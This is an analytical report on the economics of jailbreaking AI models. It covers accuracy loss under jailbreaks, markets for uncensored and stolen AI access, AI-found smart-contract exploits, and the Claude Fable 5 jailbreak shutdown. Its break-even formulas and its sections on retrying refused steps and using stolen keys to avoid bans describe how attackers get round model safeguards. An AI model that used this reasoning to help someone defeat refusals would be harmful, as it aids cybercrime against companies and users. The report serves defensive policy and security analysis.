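In 2025, wrong answers from jailbroken models seemed a serious problem for attackers. Nikolić and colleagues measured accuracy losses of up to 92% with some jailbreaks and almost none with others. A jailbreak's success rate did not indicate how much accuracy the model would lose. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Using a larger model did not reduce the losses, which were similarly high on the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

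Zhu and colleagues found the opposite trend across Claude models in 2026. One reason is that weaker models often misunderstood requests that the jailbreak had made harder to read, while stronger ones could still follow them. The researchers also asked each question in ten ways and kept the best result, as a careful attacker might. Their strongest configuration was Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning.

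| Multiple-choice test | Normal accuracy | Average accuracy when jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 97.0% | 73.2% |

The loss averaged 7.7% but varied widely between tests. The cloning test, whose questions involve long, multi-step procedures, accounted for nearly two thirds of that average. On the other four tests, the loss was between 0% and 6%.

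Small losses of accuracy can add up over a long project. Suppose an attacker needs 20 correct answers in a row, and the model is as accurate on each as it was on the graduate-level science questions. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 21% normally and 7% with a jailbreak, so the attacker would need three times as many attempts. For a single answer, the same loss of accuracy would raise the cost by only about 6%.

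The 40% loss in the researchers' preliminary trial with longer tasks fits this pattern. But they had adapted the jailbreaks only crudely, and an attacker with more time might do better. All the tests used one company's models and harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

The adaptive attack that got past them caused some of the smallest drops in multiple-choice scores. Zhu and colleagues also found no sign that the model gave worse answers under versions of the attack that fooled the classifier more thoroughly. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers worse when arguing that a model is safe.

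## The market in stolen, resold and uncensored AI access

Few criminals need to find a jailbreak themselves. For $22 to $75 a month they can subscribe to an AI service without safeguards, and for about $60 they can get unlimited use of leading models through accounts stolen from companies. These prices limit what a jailbreak of a leading model is worth for scam emails, which almost any model can write, but not for work that only a leading model can do.

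### What sellers offer

Sellers were advertising "dark AI" on criminal forums by early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Lin and colleagues studied 212 such services for *Malla* (2024) and found only eight underlying systems behind them. The services could write basic attack code, according to a summary in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of criminal forums by Hughes, Collier and Thomas.

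Most of these sellers added little to the models they used. One much-publicised service soon left the market, and people who said they had developed it admitted that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

The offers from 2026 are more varied.

| Offer | What buyers get | Price | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller recommended by "Trim" | Access to Claude | $4 for an unstated amount of use | None |
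| Trim's own platform | Automated search for weaknesses in websites, using Claude | Free for the first 50 testers | Sample reports from the seller |
| Luciferus | A model without safeguards | $22–75 a month | It gave researchers malware code, which they did not run |
| Jet Night | Unlimited use of leading models | About $60 a month | It has paying users, but also outages |

Someone using the pseudonym Trim joined a criminal forum in March 2026 and posted advice on jailbreaking Claude. Trim claimed a 90% success rate, according to the Russian news report *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026). By June, Trim was promoting a platform and looking for business partners. Nobody has independently tested the platform or the 90% figure, and sellers have reason to exaggerate.

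Luciferus, an uncensored AI service, appeared in August as an alternative to jailbreaking. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the forum advertisement lists three plans at $35 to $75 a month, while the service's website charges about 37% less for each. The seller claims to have built the model, but the security company Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that it is a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If so, customers are paying mainly for convenience. They also get a service that no AI company can patch, unlike a jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude.

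Some sellers deliver nothing. Hughes, Collier and Thomas saw a notable increase in fake offers of Claude access in the first half of 2026. These scams raise the average price of working access. If only one in three sellers charging $60 a month were honest, a buyer would spend an average of $180 to get one working month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250.

Prices could also provide evidence about safeguards. In 2023, one forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude image of a real person. Hughes, Collier and Thomas suggest tracking such prices, because they should rise if safeguards become harder to defeat. But competition from open-weight models can keep prices low even when commercial models' safeguards improve.

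### Stolen access to paid models

Companies usually connect their software to a commercial AI model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to bill. A thief who gets the key can use the model at the company's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking.

The trade is at least two years old. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes thieves who sold access to people who were in sanctioned countries or had been banned by AI providers. By the winter of 2025–26, criminals were searching for exposed AI systems on a large scale. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions in just over a month, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. That figure counts attempts on decoys, so it doesn't show how often thieves succeeded against real companies.

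The best evidence of actual losses is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November. It draws on break-ins that Google's security business Mandiant investigated in finance, retail, technology and transport. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's main figures of more than $100,000 in charges in a single day at some companies and totals of up to $1 million before the thieves lost access. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, writes that in several cases the intruders switched on AI services the company had never used.

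Google found that some criminals specialise in stealing access and others in reselling it. The resellers, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", combine many stolen keys into one subscription service. Google believes one reseller, Jet Night, can make a profit charging $60 a month only by using stolen keys.

One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, according to *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026). That is almost $2 per call, about 200 times the one cent assumed for a short text in the earlier examples, so the calls were probably for long tasks, such as programming, rather than scam messages.

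The victims of this theft can lose much more than the thieves earn. If Jet Night had 1,000 subscribers, it would take in $60,000 a month, about a seventeenth of what that company was billed for eight hours.

### When someone else pays for the attempts

With an unlimited subscription, an extra jailbreak attempt costs nothing. The subscriber only has to earn back the monthly fee. If S is that fee, T is the number of tries per month and W is the worth of one usable output, then

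break-even rate = S / (T × W)

The table applies this to a $60 subscription and the one-person scam, in which each message is worth five cents.

| Tries per month | Cost per try | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 cents | None, since even 100% is too low |
| 6,000 | 1 cent | 20% |
| 60,000 | 0.1 cents | 2% |
| 600,000 | 0.01 cents | 0.2% |

Sixty thousand tries a month is one every 43 seconds. The supplier in Google's report made calls far faster than that, although a reseller might slow down a subscriber who used that much. Someone who steals a key instead of renting access pays close to nothing per try, so their break-even success rate is also close to zero.

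A scammer using a stolen account also loses nothing of their own when the provider bans it. In the phishing example with 10,000 different emails, bans raised the break-even success rate from 9% to 87%. With a stolen account, at a tenth of a cent per try, the same campaign would break even at a success rate below 1%.

In the summer of 2026, Symantec, a security company, saw attackers send instructions for an automated hacking agent to a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, explains that with a real model, the owner would have paid for the computing and the attackers would have stayed anonymous and safe from account bans.

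The instructions also included a jailbreak. A model accessed with a stolen key has the same safeguards as it does for honest customers, so the thief still has to get past them. With stolen access, a low success rate wastes the attacker's time instead of money. At 0.1%, a subscriber who makes 60,000 tries a month would get only 60 usable outputs. That might be enough for a hacker but would be useless to a mass scammer who needs a new message for each target.

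A low success rate can also cut stolen access short. Thousands of refused requests from a company that normally uses AI to summarise invoices should look suspicious to the provider, which can warn the company. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. If the service were down a quarter of the time, a full month of use would cost $80 instead of $60.

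Companies can limit the damage without help from AI developers. Google recommends spending caps, among other measures. At $2 per call, a cap of $1,000 a day would have stopped Jet Night's supplier after about 500 calls instead of 500,000. The supplier would then have needed 1,000 keys with the same cap to make as many calls in a day. A spending cap may therefore raise costs for attackers who use stolen access more than a large improvement in the model's refusals would.

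### Open-weight models as a substitute

Criminals can get some of the same advantages, including freedom from bans, by running open-weight models instead of stealing access. They pay for hardware and electricity, or rent a server.

Their main disadvantage is that they are less capable than the leading commercial models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. For overall ability, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

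Raschka's estimate comes from benchmark scores, so the gap could be larger in practice. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found that forum members considered the models they could run offline slow, demanding on hardware and much worse than commercial ones. Raschka and the forum members could both be right, because a criminal with an ordinary computer can't run the largest open-weight models.

A gap of several months matters little for phishing, since AI-written emails already matched those of human experts in 2024. It matters more for hacking. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a model six and a half months ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

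Attackers are already using these alternatives. On 24 November 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new techniques, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

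Better safeguards on leading models would not have stopped the attacks that used open models. They could have affected the attacks that used resold access, but only where a model had reason to refuse, and much of the work in a cyberattack looks like ordinary programming or security testing.

### What a jailbreak is worth when there are alternatives

An attacker will pay for a jailbreak only if it is cheaper or better than the alternatives. Luciferus's website lists its top plan at $47 a month. If that plan meets a scammer's needs, jailbreaking a leading model can save the scammer at most $47 for each month the jailbreak works, however many emails the scammer writes. The saving is actually smaller because the scammer also has to pay for queries to the leading model.

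Forum members report that jailbreaks of commercial models usually last a week or a few days. A jailbreak that works for a week would save the scammer at most $11. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost $206 for Grok 4.5 on cyber requests and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5. The scammer would do better to subscribe to Luciferus than to look for a jailbreak, even if the leading model's safeguards were fairly weak.

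The calculation changes if the leading model does better work. Suppose a hacker attempts 100 break-ins a month and earns $1,000 from each success. The table compares a jailbroken leading model with Luciferus, excluding the cost of queries.

| Task | Success with Luciferus | Success with the leading model | Worth of a jailbreak that lasts a week | Worth of one that lasts a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
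| Writing scam emails | Equally good | Equally good | Up to $11 | Up to $47 |
| Easier break-ins | 5% | 10% | About $1,200 | About $5,000 |
| Harder break-ins | 0% | 10% | About $2,300 | About $10,000 |

In the second and third rows, the jailbreak is worth far more than the price of a subscription, because the hacker is paying for extra break-ins as well as cheaper text. Even a one-week jailbreak would justify a $206 search. A $14,200 search would still be too expensive unless the hacker attempted more break-ins, earned more from each or expected the jailbreak to last longer.

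For any one task, this advantage is temporary. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, an open-weight model will be able to do the harder break-ins in six or seven months. Even with perfect safeguards on every leading model, criminals would therefore have roughly the hacking abilities that leading models had half a year earlier. The delay gives defenders time to fix weaknesses, but its value depends on how much more dangerous the newest models are than those of six months ago.

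A seller can afford a more expensive search for a jailbreak than a single user. Just over 300 customers paying $47 each would cover a $14,200 search in one month, and five would cover a $206 search. But if hundreds of people used the jailbreak, the developer might discover it sooner, so the seller might not have a month to recover the cost.

### Evidence from criminal forums

If these services were making crime much easier, criminals would probably talk about it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas looked for such discussions in more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They picked out 97,895 threads with AI-related keywords from the three years after ChatGPT's release and analysed about 3,200 of them closely.

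They found little disruption. Many people asked for free access to uncensored chatbots, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. Experienced programmers saved some time with ordinary AI tools, while beginners still did better with ready-made attack scripts. AI had its largest effects in areas that were already heavily automated, such as social media bots, spam websites and some romance scams.

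Safeguards seemed to contribute to this. Forum members complained from late 2024 onwards that working jailbreaks were hard to find and short-lived. FAR.AI later found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 with a systematic search, though. Most criminals evidently don't run searches like that, so the cost of finding a jailbreak in a laboratory may be a poor guide to how easily a typical forum member can get one.

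The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026. Large numbers of forum members were using Claude for programming by then, but mostly for generic tasks, and many complained that they couldn't make money from the software they had built. This part of the study uses only 575 threads, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

A second study measured how often criminals mention AI. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum, for 32 AI-related terms. Only 0.30% contained any of the terms, and 62% of those came from a single hacking community. In the communities for exploiting banks and laundering money, there were eight mentions among about 17,700 posts and comments.

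Sundriyal and colleagues found that even in the hacking community, only about 1% of the content mentioned AI, though they describe AI as having saturated the communities where criminals share knowledge. That average covers almost eight years, including nearly five before ChatGPT's release, so the recent share must be higher. Their search terms also left out "AI" on its own, which many people would use. And a fraudster can write every message with ChatGPT without mentioning it on a forum, so the study measures what criminals discuss rather than which tools they use.

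Money launderers' lack of interest in AI still suggests that it may help little with the financial side of crime. In the romance-scam operations, AI helped with the chatting while senior staff continued to take the money. If turning stolen data into cash is the main difficulty, better or cheaper text will increase a criminal's profit only a little.

### Whether the autumn reports contradict the forum studies

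The autumn reports describe much more serious use of AI. In September, Google reported that a criminal had used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026). The NCSC's warning and the report on LLMjacking followed in November.

Timing explains part of the difference. The Dread data end in January 2026 and the other forum data in July, while the NCSC describes a rise that began in September. The forum studies cannot show whether AI-assisted attacks increased after their data ended.

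In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found no sign of this in the same months, so timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement. They warn that security companies have an incentive to present a few experiments as a major trend, and Google sells security services. But Google also investigates break-ins, including those by skilled groups that would never discuss their methods on a public forum.

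Forum studies are therefore better at showing what beginners and small-time fraudsters do, while investigators see more of the attackers who succeed. By July, AI may have helped the typical forum member very little but made a smaller number of capable attackers much faster.

The growth of resale services weakens one argument in the forum study. The researchers reasoned that if AI tools were really useful for crime, a market in tools and services would have appeared on the forums, though they acknowledged that some of the trade might have moved to the messaging app Telegram. By November, Google had found such a market in stolen access, and Jet Night was announcing its outages on Telegram. But people may buy cheap access for ordinary programming, or because their country is under sanctions, so we could not infer from the number of subscribers how much crime the service supports.

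The NCSC's account is the hardest to dismiss, since a government agency has less to gain from exaggerating than a company that sells protection. It partly matches the findings of the forum researchers, who also found no new kinds of attack and expected AI mainly to increase the scale of existing ones. But the researchers based their main advice, "don't panic", on finding little disruption up to July, and the sharp rise since September makes that finding a poor guide to the present.

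## Software exploits found by AI

An exploit uses a flaw in software to do something the owner doesn't want, such as stealing data or money. One exploit can earn thousands of dollars, so a hacker can profit at jailbreak success rates too low to make the one-person scam profitable. But an attack can take dozens of steps, and a model that refuses one step in ten will stop nearly all attacks that long unless the attacker can retry.

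### What a flaw is worth

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for the value of an attack:

value = (profit per exploit × people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The part in brackets corresponds to W in the profit model, the worth of one usable output. The cost includes human labour as well as AI queries.

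Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than finding one in a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Human attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software. If a flaw costs $1,000 to find and each affected user is worth 50 cents, the attacker needs more than 2,000 users to make a profit. If AI cuts the cost to $10, the attacker needs only more than 20. Rarely used programs also tend to have simpler flaws, because criminals and honest researchers had little reason to look for them.

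Carlini and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find flaws in 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. They confirmed 19 of the 54 flaws it reported and rated three as severe. The search cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. They considered this too expensive for criminals. Companies with millions of users paid an average of $501 for reports of similar flaws. If a flaw's value is proportional to the number of users, one that affects 1,000 people is worth at most 50 cents.

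AI could also raise the profit per exploit. Most ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands money to restore them. Attackers make the same threat to everyone because studying each victim would take too long. A model could instead read a victim's messages and look for whatever that person would pay most to keep private. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the emails of 150 Enron employees, it correctly identified one who was having an affair. Processing the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee, but a blackmailer who found only one victim would have to extract the full $3,000 from that person to break even.

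One of the demonstrations needed a jailbreak to get a model to search 83,741 scanned pages of government files for personal information. The model still refused 1,067 pages, or about 1.3%, but the researchers didn't look for a better jailbreak because they could do without those pages. Criminals who work through many targets can also skip the ones the model refuses. If it refuses 10% of the targets, they lose about 10% of their income.

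### Stealing from smart contracts

The value of most software flaws is hard to estimate, but some programs hold money directly. A smart contract, for example, is a program on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and transfer it automatically. Researchers can attack a copy of the blockchain and count how much money they would have stolen.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test based on 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited. With eight attempts per contract, ten AI models together exploited 207 of them and took $550 million in simulated money. Some models' training data may have included accounts of these thefts, so the researchers also tested models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They report the costs for GPT-5, which scanned each of these contracts once.

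| Result of the GPT-5 scan | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| Average cost per run | $1.22 |
| New flaws found | 2 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Average simulated revenue per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

A total profit of $218 from two finds is weak evidence that such attacks are profitable on average. Revenue also depended on timing. One contract would have yielded nearly $19,000 at its peak in June, but only about $2,500 when the model attacked it in October. The other flaw was useful to criminals, since a real attacker used it four days later to take about $1,000.

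Xiao and colleagues argue that tests of this kind should report dollars rather than success rates. On one contract in the benchmark, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, but both results would count equally in a success rate. However, dollar totals can depend on a few rich contracts. Among the contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, two accounted for 92% of the money.

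Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, compared the economics of attack and defence. They tested six models on 36 contracts with known flaws. The average cost per run ranged from 1 cent to $3.59, depending on the model. The most expensive model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54.2% of its runs.

They then imagine an attacker and a defender who both scan new contracts with the same tool and are equally likely to find a flaw first:

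attacker's profit per scan = (share of contracts with a flaw × money at stake) / 2 − cost per scan

If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw and a scan costs $3, the attacker breaks even when a flawed contract holds $6,000. The defender receives only a bounty, which Gervais and Zhou set at 10% of the money at stake, so the defender breaks even when the contract holds $60,000.

The formula assumes that a scan never misses a flaw. At o3-pro's success rate, the attacker would need between about $7,600 and $11,100, depending on whether both sides miss the same flaws. The tenfold disadvantage also applies only to outsiders who scan for bounties, because a contract's owner stands to lose all the money. If an attacker would otherwise be certain to find any flaw, a $3 scan is worthwhile for an owner with more than $3,000 at stake.

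Gervais and Zhou assume that the models never refuse. Suppose a model refuses 90% of attackers' scans but none of the defenders', and a refused scan costs as much as a completed one. Attackers would then pay $30 for each completed scan and need $60,000 to break even, the same as defenders. A safeguard with a 10% jailbreak success rate could therefore cancel out the attackers' advantage, but only if the developer could tell attackers from defenders.

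### Falling costs in 2026

Models have become much better at this since those studies. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an updated SCONE-bench with 12 contracts that attackers had exploited more recently. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next-best model. For Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5, simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months. Because there were only 12 contracts, that rate depends heavily on how much money a few of them held. Cheng and colleagues don't report what each run cost.

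*CyberChainBench* (2026), another test of smart-contract attacks, found that models that cost more to run did not necessarily score higher. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at 37 cents per case, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.2% at $14.92. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so an attacker could get most of the top model's performance on this test without a jailbreak.

*The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports that generally available AI models could not find one critical browser flaw in May 2026, but that finding it cost $43 in July and about $4 in September. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and results for a single flaw may not be typical.

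### The success rate a hacker needs

The cost of $1.22 per run makes it possible to estimate the success rate at which jailbreaks break even. A jailbreak succeeds if the model carries out the scan instead of refusing, whether or not it finds a flaw. The break-even rate depends on what the attacker already knows and on how much a run costs before the model refuses.

| Target | Revenue per completed run | Break-even rate if a refusal costs $1.22 | Break-even rate if a refusal costs 1 cent |
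|---|---|---|---|
| Recent contracts, of which 2 in 2,849 yield a find | $1.30 | 94% | 12% |
| A contract that the attacker knows the model can exploit | $1,847 | 0.07% | 0.0005% |

In the top row, the attacker spends nearly all the revenue on scanning contracts that yield nothing, so even rare refusals remove the profit. In the bottom row, one success in 1,500 tries is enough, or one in about 4,100 if each success earned $5,000. A real attacker would probably fall between the two rows, since Xiao and colleagues expect attackers to get better at picking out promising contracts.

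A refusal at the start of a run costs the attacker much less than one near the end, but a model that refuses late may already have revealed the flaw.

The cost of finding a jailbreak also matters. A search at FAR.AI's price of $206 for Grok 4.5 would have left only $12 of the profit from GPT-5's two finds. Recovering $14,200, FAR.AI's minimum for Claude Fable 5, would take about 130 finds at a profit of $109 each. At the study's rate of finds, an attacker would have to scan about 186,000 contracts, but only 2,849 recent contracts on that blockchain met the researchers' criteria. An attacker who already had a list of exploitable contracts would need to exploit only eight to cover the cost.

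### Attacks with many steps

Breaking into a company's network usually takes longer than attacking a smart contract. If an attack has k steps and the model permits each with probability q, the chance of completing it is

q^k

An attacker finishes a 50-step attack 61% of the time if the model permits 99% of steps, but only 0.5% of the time if it permits 90%.

Retries remove most of this protection. If each try succeeds 90% of the time, at least one of three tries succeeds 99.9% of the time, and an attacker who gets three tries per step completes all 50 steps about 95% of the time. The attacker would receive only five or six refusals on average.

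Whether the developer notices those refusals makes a large difference. The table assumes that each refusal has some chance of ending the attack, for example because the developer closes the account.

| Chance that a refusal ends the attack | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 100% | 0.5% |

The developer could thus cut the attacker's chance of success from 95% to 7% without making the model refuse more often. No good public evidence shows which row is realistic. Security testers trigger refusals too, so closing accounts after one refusal would also lock out many people who protect software.

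An attack with a 0.5% chance of success may still be profitable if the reward is large. Suppose exploiting the $1,847 contract took 50 steps and every failed run cost the full $1.22. The attacker would break even by completing one run in 1,500. If the attacker couldn't retry refused steps, the developer would have to refuse about 14% of steps to make the attack unprofitable. If the attacker could try each step up to three times, the developer would have to refuse about 51% of attempts.

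These calculations treat every step alike, although many steps in a real attack look like ordinary programming. Suppose the model always permits 49 steps but permits the last one only 1% of the time. It permits 98% of steps on average, but an attacker with three tries per step has only a 3% chance of finishing. If the model instead permitted each step 98% of the time, the attacker's chance would be over 99.9%. Concentrating refusals on the most dangerous step is therefore far more effective, unless the attacker can do that step by hand or with an open-weight model.

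Retries after ordinary mistakes follow a different pattern. In Gervais and Zhou's experiment, o3-pro succeeded 13.9% of the time on its first attempt. Its success rate rose to 37.5% after two attempts and 54.2% after five, compared with the 26% and 53% expected if the attempts had been independent. The second attempt helped most because the model had feedback on why the first had failed, and later attempts added less and less. An attacker therefore has to budget for retries after mistakes as well as after refusals.

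### Whether attackers are short of flaws

If attackers were limited mainly by a lack of flaws to exploit, a large increase in new flaws should lead to a similar increase in exploitation. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. According to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI.

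Cornelißen writes that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws is growing, the number exploited is growing too. At that rate, about 1,400 of the flaws in the November count would be exploited, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list of exploited flaws in all of 2025.

Over a longer period, the share fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives a figure of 1.9% for the first half of 2025. Exploitation has therefore grown more slowly than discovery.

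The security research group Cisco Talos found the same pattern using a US government list of exploited flaws (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

| Comparison | Increase in published flaws | Increase in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck: first half of 2026 and the previous six months | 45% | 10% |
| Cisco Talos: October 2026 and a year earlier | 105% | 37% |

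If the two counts in the bottom row covered the same flaws, attackers would have exploited the additional ones about a third as often as the earlier ones. In an extreme example, Microsoft's October release of security fixes covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them by then.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), however, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's estimate that exploitations grew by almost 100%. Google may be counting something different, but its estimate makes it hard to be confident that exploitation is lagging far behind discovery.

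The ratios of exploited to published flaws are also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate them, because the number of published flaws grew partly because more organisations gained the right to register them. Garrity warns that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the share of flaws exploited could still rise.

Published flaws also come largely from people who want them fixed, while an attacker who finds a flaw will keep it secret. A better test is how often attackers exploit a flaw on or before the day it is published, since they may have found it first. Garrity reports that such flaws made up 28.9% of newly listed exploited flaws in 2025 and 23.4% in the first half of 2026. That works out at about 128 flaws per half-year in 2025 and 116 in the first half of 2026. By June, then, there was no sign that AI had helped attackers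 find many more flaws before defenders did. The data end before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported from September.

For much of this period, turning a flaw into a working exploit seems to have been harder than finding the flaw. Cheng and colleagues describe a test with 41 known flaws in a browser component. All the models could trigger the flaws, but with the standard test software, only Mythos Preview took full control of the component, succeeding with 21 of the flaws. Published exploits are often useless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a supposed exploit on the code-sharing site GitHub is that it contains no exploit code.

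Attackers of ordinary software can already choose from tens of thousands of published flaws, so a jailbreak that only helps them find another may be worth little. They would gain more from a jailbreak that gets a leading model to build the exploit and carry out the rest of the attack, but that jailbreak would have to keep working through many more steps. Smart contracts are an exception because a working exploit lets the attacker take money directly.

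## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for more than two weeks. The company argued that weaker models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If so, the jailbreak was worth almost nothing to an attacker, however reliably it worked.

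### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

On Thursday evening, Amazon called government officials about a jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, declined to discuss the calls.

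An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The models stayed up, and later that day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

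No government had used export controls in this way before. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes doubts about whether the law lets the US decide who may use an AI system. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June, the government allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

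### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Officials gave two reasons for the controls. The first was the danger of the jailbreak, which they believed opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. If the officials were right, any Fable 5 user who knew the technique had access to those abilities.

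The second reason was Anthropic's conduct. Officials said the company had dismissed their concerns, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and never refused to fix anything.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers carried out the jailbreak by prompting Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could also identify these flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

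Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people who defend software normally ask.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes no side on the jailbreak's severity, which it calls contested, and argues that the government needed a standing process for assessing it. It also notes that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks. So Fable 5's safeguards could be beaten, whether or not Amazon's technique was dangerous.

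### Whether a jailbreak matters if it unlocks nothing new

The first thing to consider about a jailbreak is uplift, meaning what the model adds to the attacker's existing abilities. If Haiku 4.5 will write an exploit on request, jailbreaking Fable 5 to get the same exploit is useless, even at a 100% success rate. A jailbreak that works once in a thousand tries could be far more serious if the one success is an exploit that no other tool can produce.

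Anthropic's comparison shows that the outputs in Amazon's report were not new, but the technique might still be able to produce something more dangerous. Amazon raised the alarm two days after the release, so its researchers had little time to explore. A direct test would use the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but gives no results from such a test.

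Its best supporting evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same Commerce Department that imposed the controls. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

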